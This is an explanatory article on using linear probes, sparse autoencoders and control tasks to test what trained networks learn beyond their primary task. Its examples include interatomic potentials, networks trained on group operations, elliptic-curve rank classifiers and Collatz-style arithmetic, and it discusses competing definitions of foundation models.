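# Testing whether a trained network's internal representations make it a foundation model

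## What is a foundation model, and why ask whether a trained network is one?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many different tasks. For example, a company can train one large language model on an enormous body of text, and people can then use it for translation, programming and medical questions. Researchers train most scientific neural networks to predict just one quantity, which is the network's primary task. Such a network may still learn general information about its domain, because that information helps with the prediction. If it does, other researchers could build on it rather than start from scratch. To find out, they can test whether the concepts experts use to describe the domain are recoverable from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer.

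In materials science, for example, chemists can calculate the energy of a crystal and the forces on its atoms with density-functional theory, a slow quantum-mechanical method. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network trained to give nearly the same answers much faster. Suppose a scientist who has such a network is looking for a semiconductor. She needs to know the band gap, the energy it takes to free an electron so that it can carry current, but the network wasn't trained on band gaps. Still, a network that predicts energies across most of chemistry must somehow represent which atoms are present and how they bond, and the band gap depends on the same things.

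Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, tried this with two such networks, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, on 154,875 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. Both networks had trained on energies, forces and stresses. The researchers could use the networks' internal numbers to predict five properties outside that training, including the band gap and the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The database lists a bulk modulus for only 12,853 of the crystals, and reusing an existing network looks most attractive when known values are scarce like this.

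Mathematicians have a different reason to look inside a trained network. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* that mathematical research often ends up far from the question that started it. A network that only answers the original question is then of limited use, unless someone can extract what else it learned during training.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

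A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector *h*, the network's internal representation of that input at that layer. ORB-v3, for instance, produces 256 activations for every atom and another 256 for every bond at each layer. Pooling these activations over the crystal gives one vector for the whole material.

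The choice of layer affects what one can read from a network's representations. The first atom vectors in ORB-v3 encode only which element each atom is; information about the geometry reaches them one layer later. Stepurko and Laulainen found that the band gap became much easier to predict deeper in the network, while density was easiest to predict near the start. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that earlier "backbone" features hold information that cannot be reconstructed from the last layer's features.

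There are two ways to put a trained network to a new use. One is to keep its weights fixed and train a small separate model on its activations, which are then a frozen representation. Kim, Park and Li (2025) built a whole prediction pipeline this way in *Leveraging neural network interatomic potentials for a foundation model of chemistry*. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the network's own weights by continuing to train it on the new task. Fine-tuning is a sensible way to get good predictions, but using it to find out what the network had already learned is risky because the representation changes during the measurement. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this can destroy the structure a researcher is looking for. The new output layer starts from random weights, and early training updates can distort the rest of the network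 to suit it.

The small model trained on frozen activations is called a probe. The simplest sort, a linear probe, computes

predicted concept = *Wh* + *b*

where *W* holds one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. The researcher collects inputs for which the true value *s* of the concept is known, runs them through the frozen network, and chooses *W* and *b* by least squares, that is, to minimise the average of (*s* − (*Wh* + *b*))² over those inputs. Nothing else changes.

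Here is an invented example with a layer of only two activations.

| Crystal | First activation | Second activation | True band gap (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Least squares gives *W* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. For crystal A, the probe then predicts 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which is correct, and its predictions for B and C are correct too. But with two weights and a constant to choose, the probe could have matched any three band gaps on these activations, so it has to be tested on a crystal it has not seen. Suppose crystal D has activations 1.5 and 1.5. The probe predicts 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0 eV. If the true value is 2.2 eV, the network's activations do seem to carry some information about band gaps, though we would want to test many more crystals before believing it.

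Stepurko and Laulainen fitted their probes on four fifths of the crystals and tested them on the rest, scoring the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For the band gap, a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, reached 0.77 on ORB-v3 and 0.79 on UMA-S. Boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of probe, reached 0.89 and 0.91 on the same activations, so a good part of the information was in a form that a weighted sum could not pick up. The trees scored 0.70 when given only each crystal's chemical composition.

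A more flexible probe's success tells us less about the network, because the probe can compute the concept itself from other information in the activations. Even a linear probe needs controls before its score tells us much. When Stepurko and Laulainen replaced the trained weights with random ones, the band-gap score dropped by 0.27 to 0.30, but the density score dropped by at most 0.06, so most of the density information a probe recovers was available without training the network.

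A probe also has a more basic limitation, because somebody must name the concept beforehand and supply true values for it. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to representations of the Earth's surface. Its autoencoder turns a vector *e* into a much longer code *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the vector as *ê* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*. Training minimises the squared difference between *e* and *ê*. In one set-up, the code had 1,024 entries, of which 16 on average were active per pixel. Allowing so few active entries pushes each feature to specialise in one recurring pattern, which a researcher can then try to identify by inspecting the inputs that activate the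 feature.

The features are not always stable, though. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few huge activations dominate the representation. On average, 47 of the 50 features ranked most important in one training run had no match in a second run. Most of them reconstructed the same dominant direction, but differently in each run. When the researchers removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred. If a scientist already has a concept in mind, simple linear methods may also work just as well. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

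### Definitions of a foundation model

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They used it for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks", meaning tasks that come after the original training. Their examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. Such models rely on transfer learning, a decades-old technique in which a network is trained on one task (pretraining) and what it has learned is then used for another. The scale was new, and so was the extent to which other work had come to depend on a single model. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished in itself but serves as the common basis for many others.

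The Stanford definition sets no threshold for how broad the training data must be, and fields have set their own. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues, 2025), a review of brain imaging, counts training data as diverse enough if it covers two imaging methods, two organs, or two brain diseases. Data that meets this standard can be far narrower than the text of the internet.

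In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers in the field call their models foundation models without showing that they generalise, and they propose a stricter definition. The model must learn from data, which rules out widely used classical solvers such as the finite element method. Its training must cover a broad distribution of applications or physical systems. It must then perform well across different scientific problems, geometries, tasks and physical conditions, without retraining from scratch or changes to its architecture. They allow that such a model may exist, but find that the usual candidates don't meet the definition. For example, one pretrained network for solving differential equations transfers to new equations only after compute-intensive fine-tuning.

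Particle physics, by contrast, has used a looser definition. Hallin (2025), in *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, reduces the Stanford definition to three conditions. Developers must have pretrained the model on a large amount of data with the "explicit intention" of creating a representation that serves other tasks. They must then have fine-tuned it for a different task, or for the same type of task on a different dataset. The fine-tuned model must also perform better than the same model trained without the pretrained representation. Hallin does not require a minimum number or variety of tasks. She also does not apply the intention condition very strictly, since her review includes L-GATr, a network whose developers never claimed to have built a foundation model.

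Hallin's last condition has no counterpart in the other two definitions. It seems to me the most useful part of the three, because it gives us a way to measure whether the label applies.

It requires a comparison with a network that never had the pretraining, and the comparison can come out either way.

A network trained on narrow data can pass this test. In *Enhancing next token prediction based pre-training for jet foundation models*, Birk, Hallin and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on 100 million simulated jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. Its main task was to predict the next particle in a jet. They then fine-tuned it to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from more ordinary jets in a second dataset, simulated for a different detector. With anywhere from 1,000 to 1.2 million labelled jets, the pretrained network classified more accurately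 than one trained from scratch. When they fine-tuned it to classify jets from the original dataset, the advantage disappeared by about a million labelled jets. Pretraining helped most when there were few labelled jets.

This network meets Hallin's conditions. It is hard to see how it could meet the Stanford definition, because it trained only on simulated jets within one range of momentum, unless one sets the bar for breadth as low as the brain-imaging review does. The networks of Kvinge and colleagues trained on even narrower data. Some learned only addition modulo 100, which has just 10,000 possible pairs of inputs. Discoveries about their internal representations can't make that data broad or even large. But those representations might still make some other task about the same arithmetic easier to learn, which is worth knowing whatever one calls the network. The more modest term "foundation-like"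 fits such cases better. A network is foundation-like if it was trained for one task and its representations can be reused for other tasks in the same domain.

### Three claims about a trained network

These definitions concern the training data and the performance on later tasks, and none requires a particular concept to be present inside the network. Finding the band gap in a network's activations therefore does not show that the network meets any of them. The finding is at most a reason to expect that the network will be useful elsewhere, and that inference involves three claims that are easy to confuse.

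The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the network. A probe tests this directly, and Stepurko and Laulainen have good evidence that the band gap can be read.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the concept for its primary task. Probes cannot establish this, because a network may encode information without using it. Stepurko and Laulainen state that their results do not show whether the two networks use the properties to predict energies or forces. To test this, a researcher has to intervene by changing the internal representation, for example so that it encodes a larger band gap, and check whether the output changes as predicted. The answer matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know what physics the network has learned, though it may not matter to one who only wants band gaps.

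The remaining claim is that the representation helps with new tasks more than simpler alternatives would. This is the claim that bears on whether a network is foundation-like, and being able to read a concept from the representation does not guarantee it. Probes trained on all the training crystals read density almost perfectly from both networks. But with 20,000 labelled crystals, a small network that Stepurko and Laulainen trained from scratch predicted density better (R² of 0.996) than probes on ORB-v3 (0.93) or UMA-S (0.92). Density follows directly from the atomic masses and the size of the crystal's repeating cell, so the large networks had little to add. The band gap can't be calculated so simply, and for that property the small network's R² was still 0.22 to 0.24 lower than the probes'.

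## What does a network trained on one mathematical task learn beyond that task?

Small mathematical problems are good for checking what a network learns beyond its primary task, because the concepts have exact definitions and a computer can work out their true values for every possible input. Kvinge and colleagues chose one of the simplest such problems, training networks to combine two elements of a group (defined below). They then looked for concepts from a first algebra course, such as the identity element and commutativity.

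Kvinge and colleagues did this because they are dissatisfied with how people apply machine learning to mathematics. Most projects follow what they call an "exam-style paradigm", in which someone poses a question and builds a system to answer it. They want more than an answer, and the same concern arises with much larger results. Mathematicians have had a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis since November 2026, but the Clay Mathematics Institute expects that getting from there to "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Kvinge and colleagues hope that small networks, which almost any researcher has the resources to train, contain useful structure beyond what they were trained to learn.

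### Groups and commuting pairs

A group is a set *G* with an operation ⋆ that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation must be associative, so that (*a* ⋆ *b*) ⋆ *c* = *a* ⋆ (*b* ⋆ *c*). There must be an identity element *e* such that *e* ⋆ *a* = *a* ⋆ *e* = *a* for every *a*. Every element must also have an inverse that combines with it to give *e*. For example, the numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6, which means subtracting 6 from any sum of 6 or more. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 4. This group is called the cyclic group of order six, where "order" means the number of elements.

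Addition is commutative, meaning that *a* ⋆ *b* = *b* ⋆ *a* for every pair, but rearranging cards is not. The group S<sub>3</sub> consists of the six ways to rearrange three cards: leaving them alone, swapping two of them (three ways), or moving all three round by one place, left or right. If the cards start as ABC, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

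Of the 36 ordered pairs in S<sub>3</sub>, 18 commute. The identity, which leaves the cards alone, commutes with all six elements, which gives 6 pairs. Each of the three swaps commutes only with itself and the identity, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Each of the two rotations commutes with itself, the other rotation and the identity, which gives another 2 × 3 = 6. A probe fitted to a network trained on S<sub>3</sub> to predict whether a pair commutes would therefore score 50% if it ignored the network and always output "yes".

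The accuracy of a probe that predicts whether two elements commute can't be interpreted without knowing the group. In the cyclic group of order six, all 36 pairs commute, so a probe that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In S<sub>5</sub>, the group of 120 rearrangements of five cards, only 840 of the 14,400 pairs commute, so a probe that always answered "no" would score 94%.

### The networks and the tests

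Kvinge and colleagues worked with fifteen groups. Seven were cyclic, with 64 to 512 elements. Three were groups of rearrangements (S<sub>4</sub>, S<sub>5</sub> and S<sub>6</sub>), and five were dihedral groups, which contain the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon.

They used two architectures, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a transformer. An MLP passes its input through successive layers of weighted sums and sets negative results to zero between layers. Here its input has two blocks of units, each with one unit per group element, and a pair (*a*, *b*) switches on one unit in each block. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, reads a sequence of tokens, here *a*, *b* and an equals sign. A mechanism called attention moves information between the positions, and the network makes its prediction at the equals sign. Both networks receive the elements as bare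 labels, with no information that 3 and 4 are neighbours or that 0 is special.

The researchers trained a transformer on addition modulo 100, using 80% of the 10,000 possible pairs and keeping the rest for testing. It had four attention blocks and four MLP blocks, with 1,000 activations per token. For the symmetries of a 30-sided polygon, they used an MLP with two layers of 1,000 units. The suite had seven tests.

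| Test | What the researchers measured | Did they find evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric consistency | How often the network gives (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) the same answer | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution symmetric consistency | The same, for pairs with an element absent from training | Yes |
| Symmetric representational similarity | How similar the activations for (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) are | Yes |
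| Identity accuracy | Accuracy on pairs that include the identity, against overall accuracy | No |
| Identity generalisation | Accuracy when the identity meets an element absent from training | No |
| Subgroup accuracy | Accuracy on pairs inside a subgroup, against overall accuracy | No |
| Subgroup probing | Whether a linear probe can pick out the pairs inside a subgroup | Yes |

### Commutativity

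The only commutative groups in the study were the cyclic ones. Every pair in these groups commutes, so a probe has no non-commuting pairs to tell apart from commuting ones. Kvinge and colleagues instead compared what the network did with a pair and with the same pair reversed. Agreement alone proves little, because any perfectly accurate network, even one that works as a look-up table, gives the same answer for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. They therefore also measured agreement on pairs that share an answer but are not reversals of each other, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5.

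In the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the networks gave almost every input the same wrong answer, so both kinds of agreement were high. Both then fell, but agreement on same-answer pairs fell much further and took longer to recover. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks handle swapped inputs by a separate mechanism, which would be a rudimentary concept of commutativity.

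They also removed one element from the training data altogether and tested the network on pairs containing it. Agreement between mirrored pairs dropped and did not recover, though it stayed above the 1% they would expect from independent guesses among 100 answers. That benchmark is lenient, because if a network spread its guesses evenly over only ten of the answers, two unrelated guesses would match 10% of the time.

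They compared the activations using cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Across five transformers trained on addition modulo 100, mirrored pairs had more similar activations than same-answer pairs.

Some of this similarity surely comes from the architecture. A transformer uses the same vector for the token 3 wherever it appears, apart from an adjustment for position, and Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that this design suits transformers to commutativity. The two-layer network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. Each hidden unit receives only the sum of the two input vectors, *h<sub>x</sub>* + *h<sub>y</sub>*, so swapping the inputs cannot change the output, and the network would pass the symmetric-consistency test perfectly before any training. The transformers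 could have treated the two orders differently, so their results are stronger evidence of learning, but how much stronger depends on how symmetric they were before training. Kvinge and colleagues call each test weak evidence on its own and conclude that the networks learn "some notion of commutativity but this is not robust".

### The identity element

A person who recognizes the identity element *e* can immediately fill in its whole row and column of the table. The networks showed no sign of this. Their accuracy on pairs containing *e* rose in step with their overall accuracy, and no network could reliably predict *g* ⋆ *e* = *g* when *g* had been absent from training.

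The failure on absent elements was almost inevitable for the MLPs, whatever they had learned about *e*. An MLP has separate input and output units for *g*, connected only through weights that training adjusts. If *g* never occurs as an input, training never fits the weights leaving its input unit, so the network has no way to match the two units, whereas a person sees the same symbol in the question and the answer. The test can detect a general rule for copying, but this input format makes it almost impossible for an MLP to learn one.

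Kvinge and colleagues suggest that commutativity might be easier to find than the identity because a network benefits from a concept that simplifies many instances of its task. Commutativity applies to every pair, but the identity appears in only 2|*G*| − 1 of the |*G*|² pairs, which for addition modulo 100 is 199 out of 10,000. They also could not determine what a concept of the identity would look like in activation space, so their negative result does not show whether the networks lack the concept or the tests missed it.

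### Subgroups

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, so combining two of its elements always gives another of its elements. The even numbers form a subgroup under addition modulo 100. In S<sub>5</sub>, the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps form the alternating subgroup. Information about subgroups does not obviously help with the primary task, and the networks did not master any subgroup earlier than the rest of the table.

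The probes were more successful. For each pair, Kvinge and colleagues recorded the activations at a given layer and trained a linear probe to predict whether both elements belonged to the subgroup. To account for uneven labels, they also trained control probes on random sets of the same size. Half the elements of S<sub>5</sub> are even, so only a quarter of the pairs lie inside the alternating subgroup. Without rebalancing, a probe that always answers "no" is therefore 75% accurate for that subgroup and for any random set of 60 elements. The probes generally did substantially better on the subgroups than on the random sets, especially in later layers.

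The layer matters because a probe can recognise any set of elements perfectly from an MLP's input, by giving weight 1 to the set's units in both blocks and checking whether the total reaches 2. Success at the input is therefore not evidence that the network represents subgroups. The network scrambles this information as it computes its answer, so if true subgroups remain readable for longer than random sets, the computation must preserve subgroup structure in some way. In a transformer, by contrast, the equals sign is the same for every pair, so its position carries no information about the pair until attention adds some.

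However, subgroup probes did little better than guessing on some networks that predicted the group operation accurately. On S<sub>5</sub>, the alternating subgroup was undetectable in transformers that converged after 20 to 50 epochs but detectable in those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that slower training leads to cleaner solutions with more algebraic structure, and they recommend training many networks when looking for mathematics in them.

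### What finding a concept adds to the table

The full multiplication table determines every property in the study. An operation is commutative if its table is symmetric about the diagonal. The identity's row repeats the column headings, and a set of elements is a subgroup if the entries where its rows and columns cross are all in the set. For addition modulo 100, a short program can confirm commutativity by comparing 4,950 pairs of entries. These checks don't require a neural network, and training a probe for a property requires its true values anyway.

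The probe result is evidence that the network organised the data along lines that mathematicians also found useful. The table determines membership of a random set of 60 elements just as fully as membership of the alternating subgroup, yet subgroup membership is easier to read from the network's activations. A look-up table would not be expected to show this difference. The result also doesn't simply reflect the network's answer, because two odd rearrangements combine into an even one, so the answer alone does not settle whether both inputs were even. This matters for the formal condition that a concept not be contained in the output.

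This could be useful where no one can write down the table, or where no one has named the property. The largest sporadic group, the monster, has about 10<sup>53</sup> elements, far too many for a written table. But the study doesn't test either situation. Kvinge and colleagues say that they knew in advance which structures to look for, and that knowing what to look for is the main difficulty.

### Earlier work on the circuits

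In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already examined how such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The network memorised the training examples early and only much later began to answer new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking.

The algorithm they found resembles adding on a clock face. Picture a dial with 113 marks. The network places *a* at an angle proportional to *a*, turns the dial by the angle for *b*, and arrives at the mark for *a* + *b*. Going past the top of the dial does the subtraction of 113 automatically, so that 100 + 20 lands on 7. In symbols, the network represents each number by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and combines them with the identity

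cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. The network used five such dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their scores all peak at the correct answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. The researchers confirmed this by removing the five frequencies, which reduced accuracy to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies improved performance slightly.

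Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account to other groups by replacing angles with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. They call this assignment a representation (a different sense from a network's internal representation), and it is irreducible if it cannot be broken into smaller ones. A network trained on S<sub>5</sub> relied on two irreducible representations, one that assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones, and another that uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together they accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores.

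The +1 and −1 plausibly explain why Kvinge and colleagues could sometimes read out the alternating subgroup, which consists of exactly the elements with +1. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, likewise found a few neurons tied to this subgroup in every network they trained on S<sub>5</sub> or S<sub>6</sub>. Some of the probes may have failed because, at the position the probe reads, those networks kept only the parity of the combined rearrangement. That parity is the same for two even inputs as for two odd ones, so a probe restricted to it could do no better than the 75% from always answering "no".

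Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network uses also depends on its random starting weights. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe similar disagreements over modular addition alone, where changes to the training settings produced different circuits. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about what the circuits have in common. For every finite group, under an idealised form of training on a complete table, each neuron of a two-layer network almost surely settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). Unlike the network built for addition, this one has separate weights for its left and right inputs, because *a* ⋆ *b* and *b* ⋆ *a* can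 differ.

A failure to find structure in a network may reflect the choice of analysis, as it did for multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers analysed networks that had learned this task using the frequencies suited to addition, found a dense mixture, and concluded that the algorithm was hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats the analysis with the frequencies suited to multiplication and finds a sparse mixture. The network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, then uses the dial. Networks may also represent the identity element in a way that no test proposed so far can detect.

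### Elliptic curves and their ranks

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, studies elliptic curves, which involve a harder primary task and a more advanced concept. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Number theorists study its rational points, where *x* and *y* are both fractions. Mathematicians can combine these points by drawing lines through them, and Bischoff (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that they too form a group.

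A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinite families of rational points. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points, while a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all of which can be generated from one starting point. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

Ranks are hard to compute, but counting solutions modulo a prime *p* is easy. Take *y*² = *x*³ − *x* modulo 5. Trying all values gives seven solutions, and by convention one adds a "point at infinity", making eight. The Frobenius trace compares this count with *p* + 1:

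*a<sub>p</sub>* = *p* + 1 − (number of points modulo *p*),

so here *a*<sub>5</sub> = 6 − 8 = −2. Modulo 13 the same curve also has eight points, and *a*<sub>13</sub> = 14 − 8 = 6. Curves with infinitely many rational points tend to have more points modulo primes as well, and therefore lower traces. One prime isn't enough to go on, though. This curve has rank 0 in spite of its negative trace at 5.

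Konda trained small transformers to classify a curve as rank 0 or rank 1 from its first 128 traces. The dataset had 62,298 curves. Fifty networks with different random starts reached about 98.7% accuracy on rank 0 and 99.5% on rank 1. Many test curves had close relatives in the training data with identical traces. On the 16% of test curves with neither such a relative nor a near match, the network Konda studied most closely was still 98.9% accurate.

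### Twenty neurons and a known formula

The last layer of each network contains 512 neurons. Konda ranked these neurons in the chosen network by how differently they respond to the two classes and fitted a probe to the top 20. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.992, which is the probability that it scores a random curve of one class above a random curve of the other, so 0.5 is chance. With the network's own output weights, the same 20 neurons reached only 0.956, so the probe used them better than the network did. The ten neurons with the largest output weights were all outside the 100 most informative. The top 20 neurons are enough to tell the ranks apart, but the network may also rely on other neurons.

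What do the neurons compute? Number theorists already had a rule of thumb for estimating rank, the Mestre-Nagao sum. Up to some bound *B*, and leaving out a few exceptional primes, it is

*S* = (1/log *B*) × Σ *a<sub>p</sub>* (log *p*)/*p*.

If the sum converges as *B* grows, theory predicts a limit of ½ minus the rank, which is ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. Konda approximated the input to each of the 20 neurons by a weighted sum of the traces and compared the weights with (log *p*)/*p*. For the most informative neuron, the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the weights, was 0.997, and the Pearson correlation, which compares their sizes, was 0.952. Two more of the top five neurons matched about as well in order, and the remaining two matched only loosely, at 0.59 and 0.65.

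The rank correlation of 0.997 is weaker evidence than it looks, because over the 31 primes below 128 the simpler weights 1/*p* fall in nearly the same order as (log *p*)/*p* and would score above 0.999. The Pearson correlation separates the two sets of weights better, since 1/*p* would score about 0.88 on it. So the neuron resembles the Mestre-Nagao weights somewhat more closely than 1/*p* does.

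The fifty networks were also far more alike than those trained on groups. Any two of them gave the same answer for more than 98.8% of the test curves. In all fifty, attention was at least twice as strong on prime positions as on composite ones, although nothing in the input marked which positions were prime.

### How far does log *L*(*E*, 1) lie beyond the task?

The traces of a curve *E* also define a function *L*(*E*, *s*), whose value at *s* = 1 is closely tied to the rank. This value is zero for rank-1 curves and positive for the rank-0 curves, so its logarithm exists only for the latter. On the rank-0 curves, Konda tested whether a linear probe could predict log *L*(*E*, 1) from the 128 activations that the network uses for its decision. The probe's R², averaged over the fifty networks, was 0.944. It was 0.962 after Konda controlled for the conductor, which measures a curve's arithmetic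 complexity. A network trained directly to predict log *L*(*E*, 1) reached an R² of 0.953.

The network's only training labels were 0 and 1, which put all rank-0 curves in one class. Its activations nevertheless order these curves by a quantity that number theorists care about.

But *L*(*E*, 1) is very close to the task. Konda labelled the curves by analytic rank, which is 0 precisely when *L*(*E*, 1) is not zero. The network had to decide whether a number is zero from incomplete information, and estimating the number is a natural way to do that. Curves are easier to classify when *L*(*E*, 1) is large than when it is tiny, so even the network's confidence may track the value. For example, among rank-0 curves, the activation of the most informative neuron rises with log *L*(*E*, 1), with a Spearman correlation of 0.827. Much of the remaining information about *L*(*E*, 1) may come directly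 from the traces. Taking logarithms turns the product that defines *L* into a sum to which each prime contributes roughly *a<sub>p</sub>*/*p*, so fitting the same probe to the 128 raw traces would show how much the network had added.

Konda also probed for more distant concepts. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture expresses *L*(*E*, 1) for rank-0 curves in terms of several other invariants, including the curve's real period and the number of its rational points of finite order. The network had learned *L*(*E*, 1), but the probes recovered little or no signal for these individual invariants. Konda had expected this because finitely many traces do not determine such global properties.

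### Loop lengths and squarefree numbers

A network's mistakes sometimes reveal a concept it has learned, without any probe. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a calculation from the Collatz problem. The calculation starts with an odd number *n*, repeatedly replaces it with (3*n* + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves the result until it is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives 11, 17, 26 and 13. The last binary digits of the starting number determine how many times each of these two loops runs.

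The researchers trained 56 models, each writing numbers in a different base, and final accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. Yet all the models learned the same classes of input in the same order, and each class corresponded to particular loop lengths. In over 90% of failures, the model did the right arithmetic with the wrong loop length. The answer is hard to compute without the loop lengths, even though they are not part of it, so they fit the suggestion by Kvinge and colleagues that networks learn concepts that simplify many instances of the task.

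A network can also predict well by learning something much simpler than the intended concept. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, trained transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, those that no square larger than 1 divides. The input gave only each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes, which do not directly show whether a square divides it. Always guessing "squarefree" is right 60.8% of the time, and the best network reached 70.6%. It was probably not reconstructing the number from its remainders, because similar networks failed when Lowry-Duda trained them on tasks that required this. A network that saw only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 did almost as well, at 70.1%. Parity is enough to explain these results. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, against 41% of even ones, so guessing "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree"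 for even ones is right 70.3% of the time.

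## When does a successful probe show that the network learned something?

Kvinge and colleagues compared their subgroup probes with probes for random sets because a probe, given enough labelled examples, may learn which inputs belong to a set with little help from how the network organised its activations. A probe can also succeed because the input already reveals the concept and the network only passes it along. Or the network may have so many varied features that some weighted sum of them matches almost any concept, even if all the network's weights are random. Researchers can check for these three possibilities by training probes on random labels, on the raw input, and on the activations of an untrained network, respectively.

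### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted the word's part of speech from this vector, choosing among 45 tags. To see how much a probe could achieve by memorising, they built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

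Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP could memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its success tells us less about ELMo. The MLP didn't need that much capacity, since with 10 hidden units it still reached 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

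The random sets of Kvinge and colleagues work in the same way, since each group element is always either in the set or out of it. In other domains, a researcher has to think about what a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers studied outperformed this second control.

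Shuffling labels across all examples, with no such structure, is a much weaker control. No probe can predict shuffled labels for examples it has not seen, so the control score stays near chance however much the probe can memorise. This control can reveal mistakes such as test data leaking into training, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) argues more generally that a control that cannot fail should never count as evidence on its own.

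### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a concept *T* and a representation *R*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

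where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the concept and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. A probe's performance gives a lower estimate of this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation.

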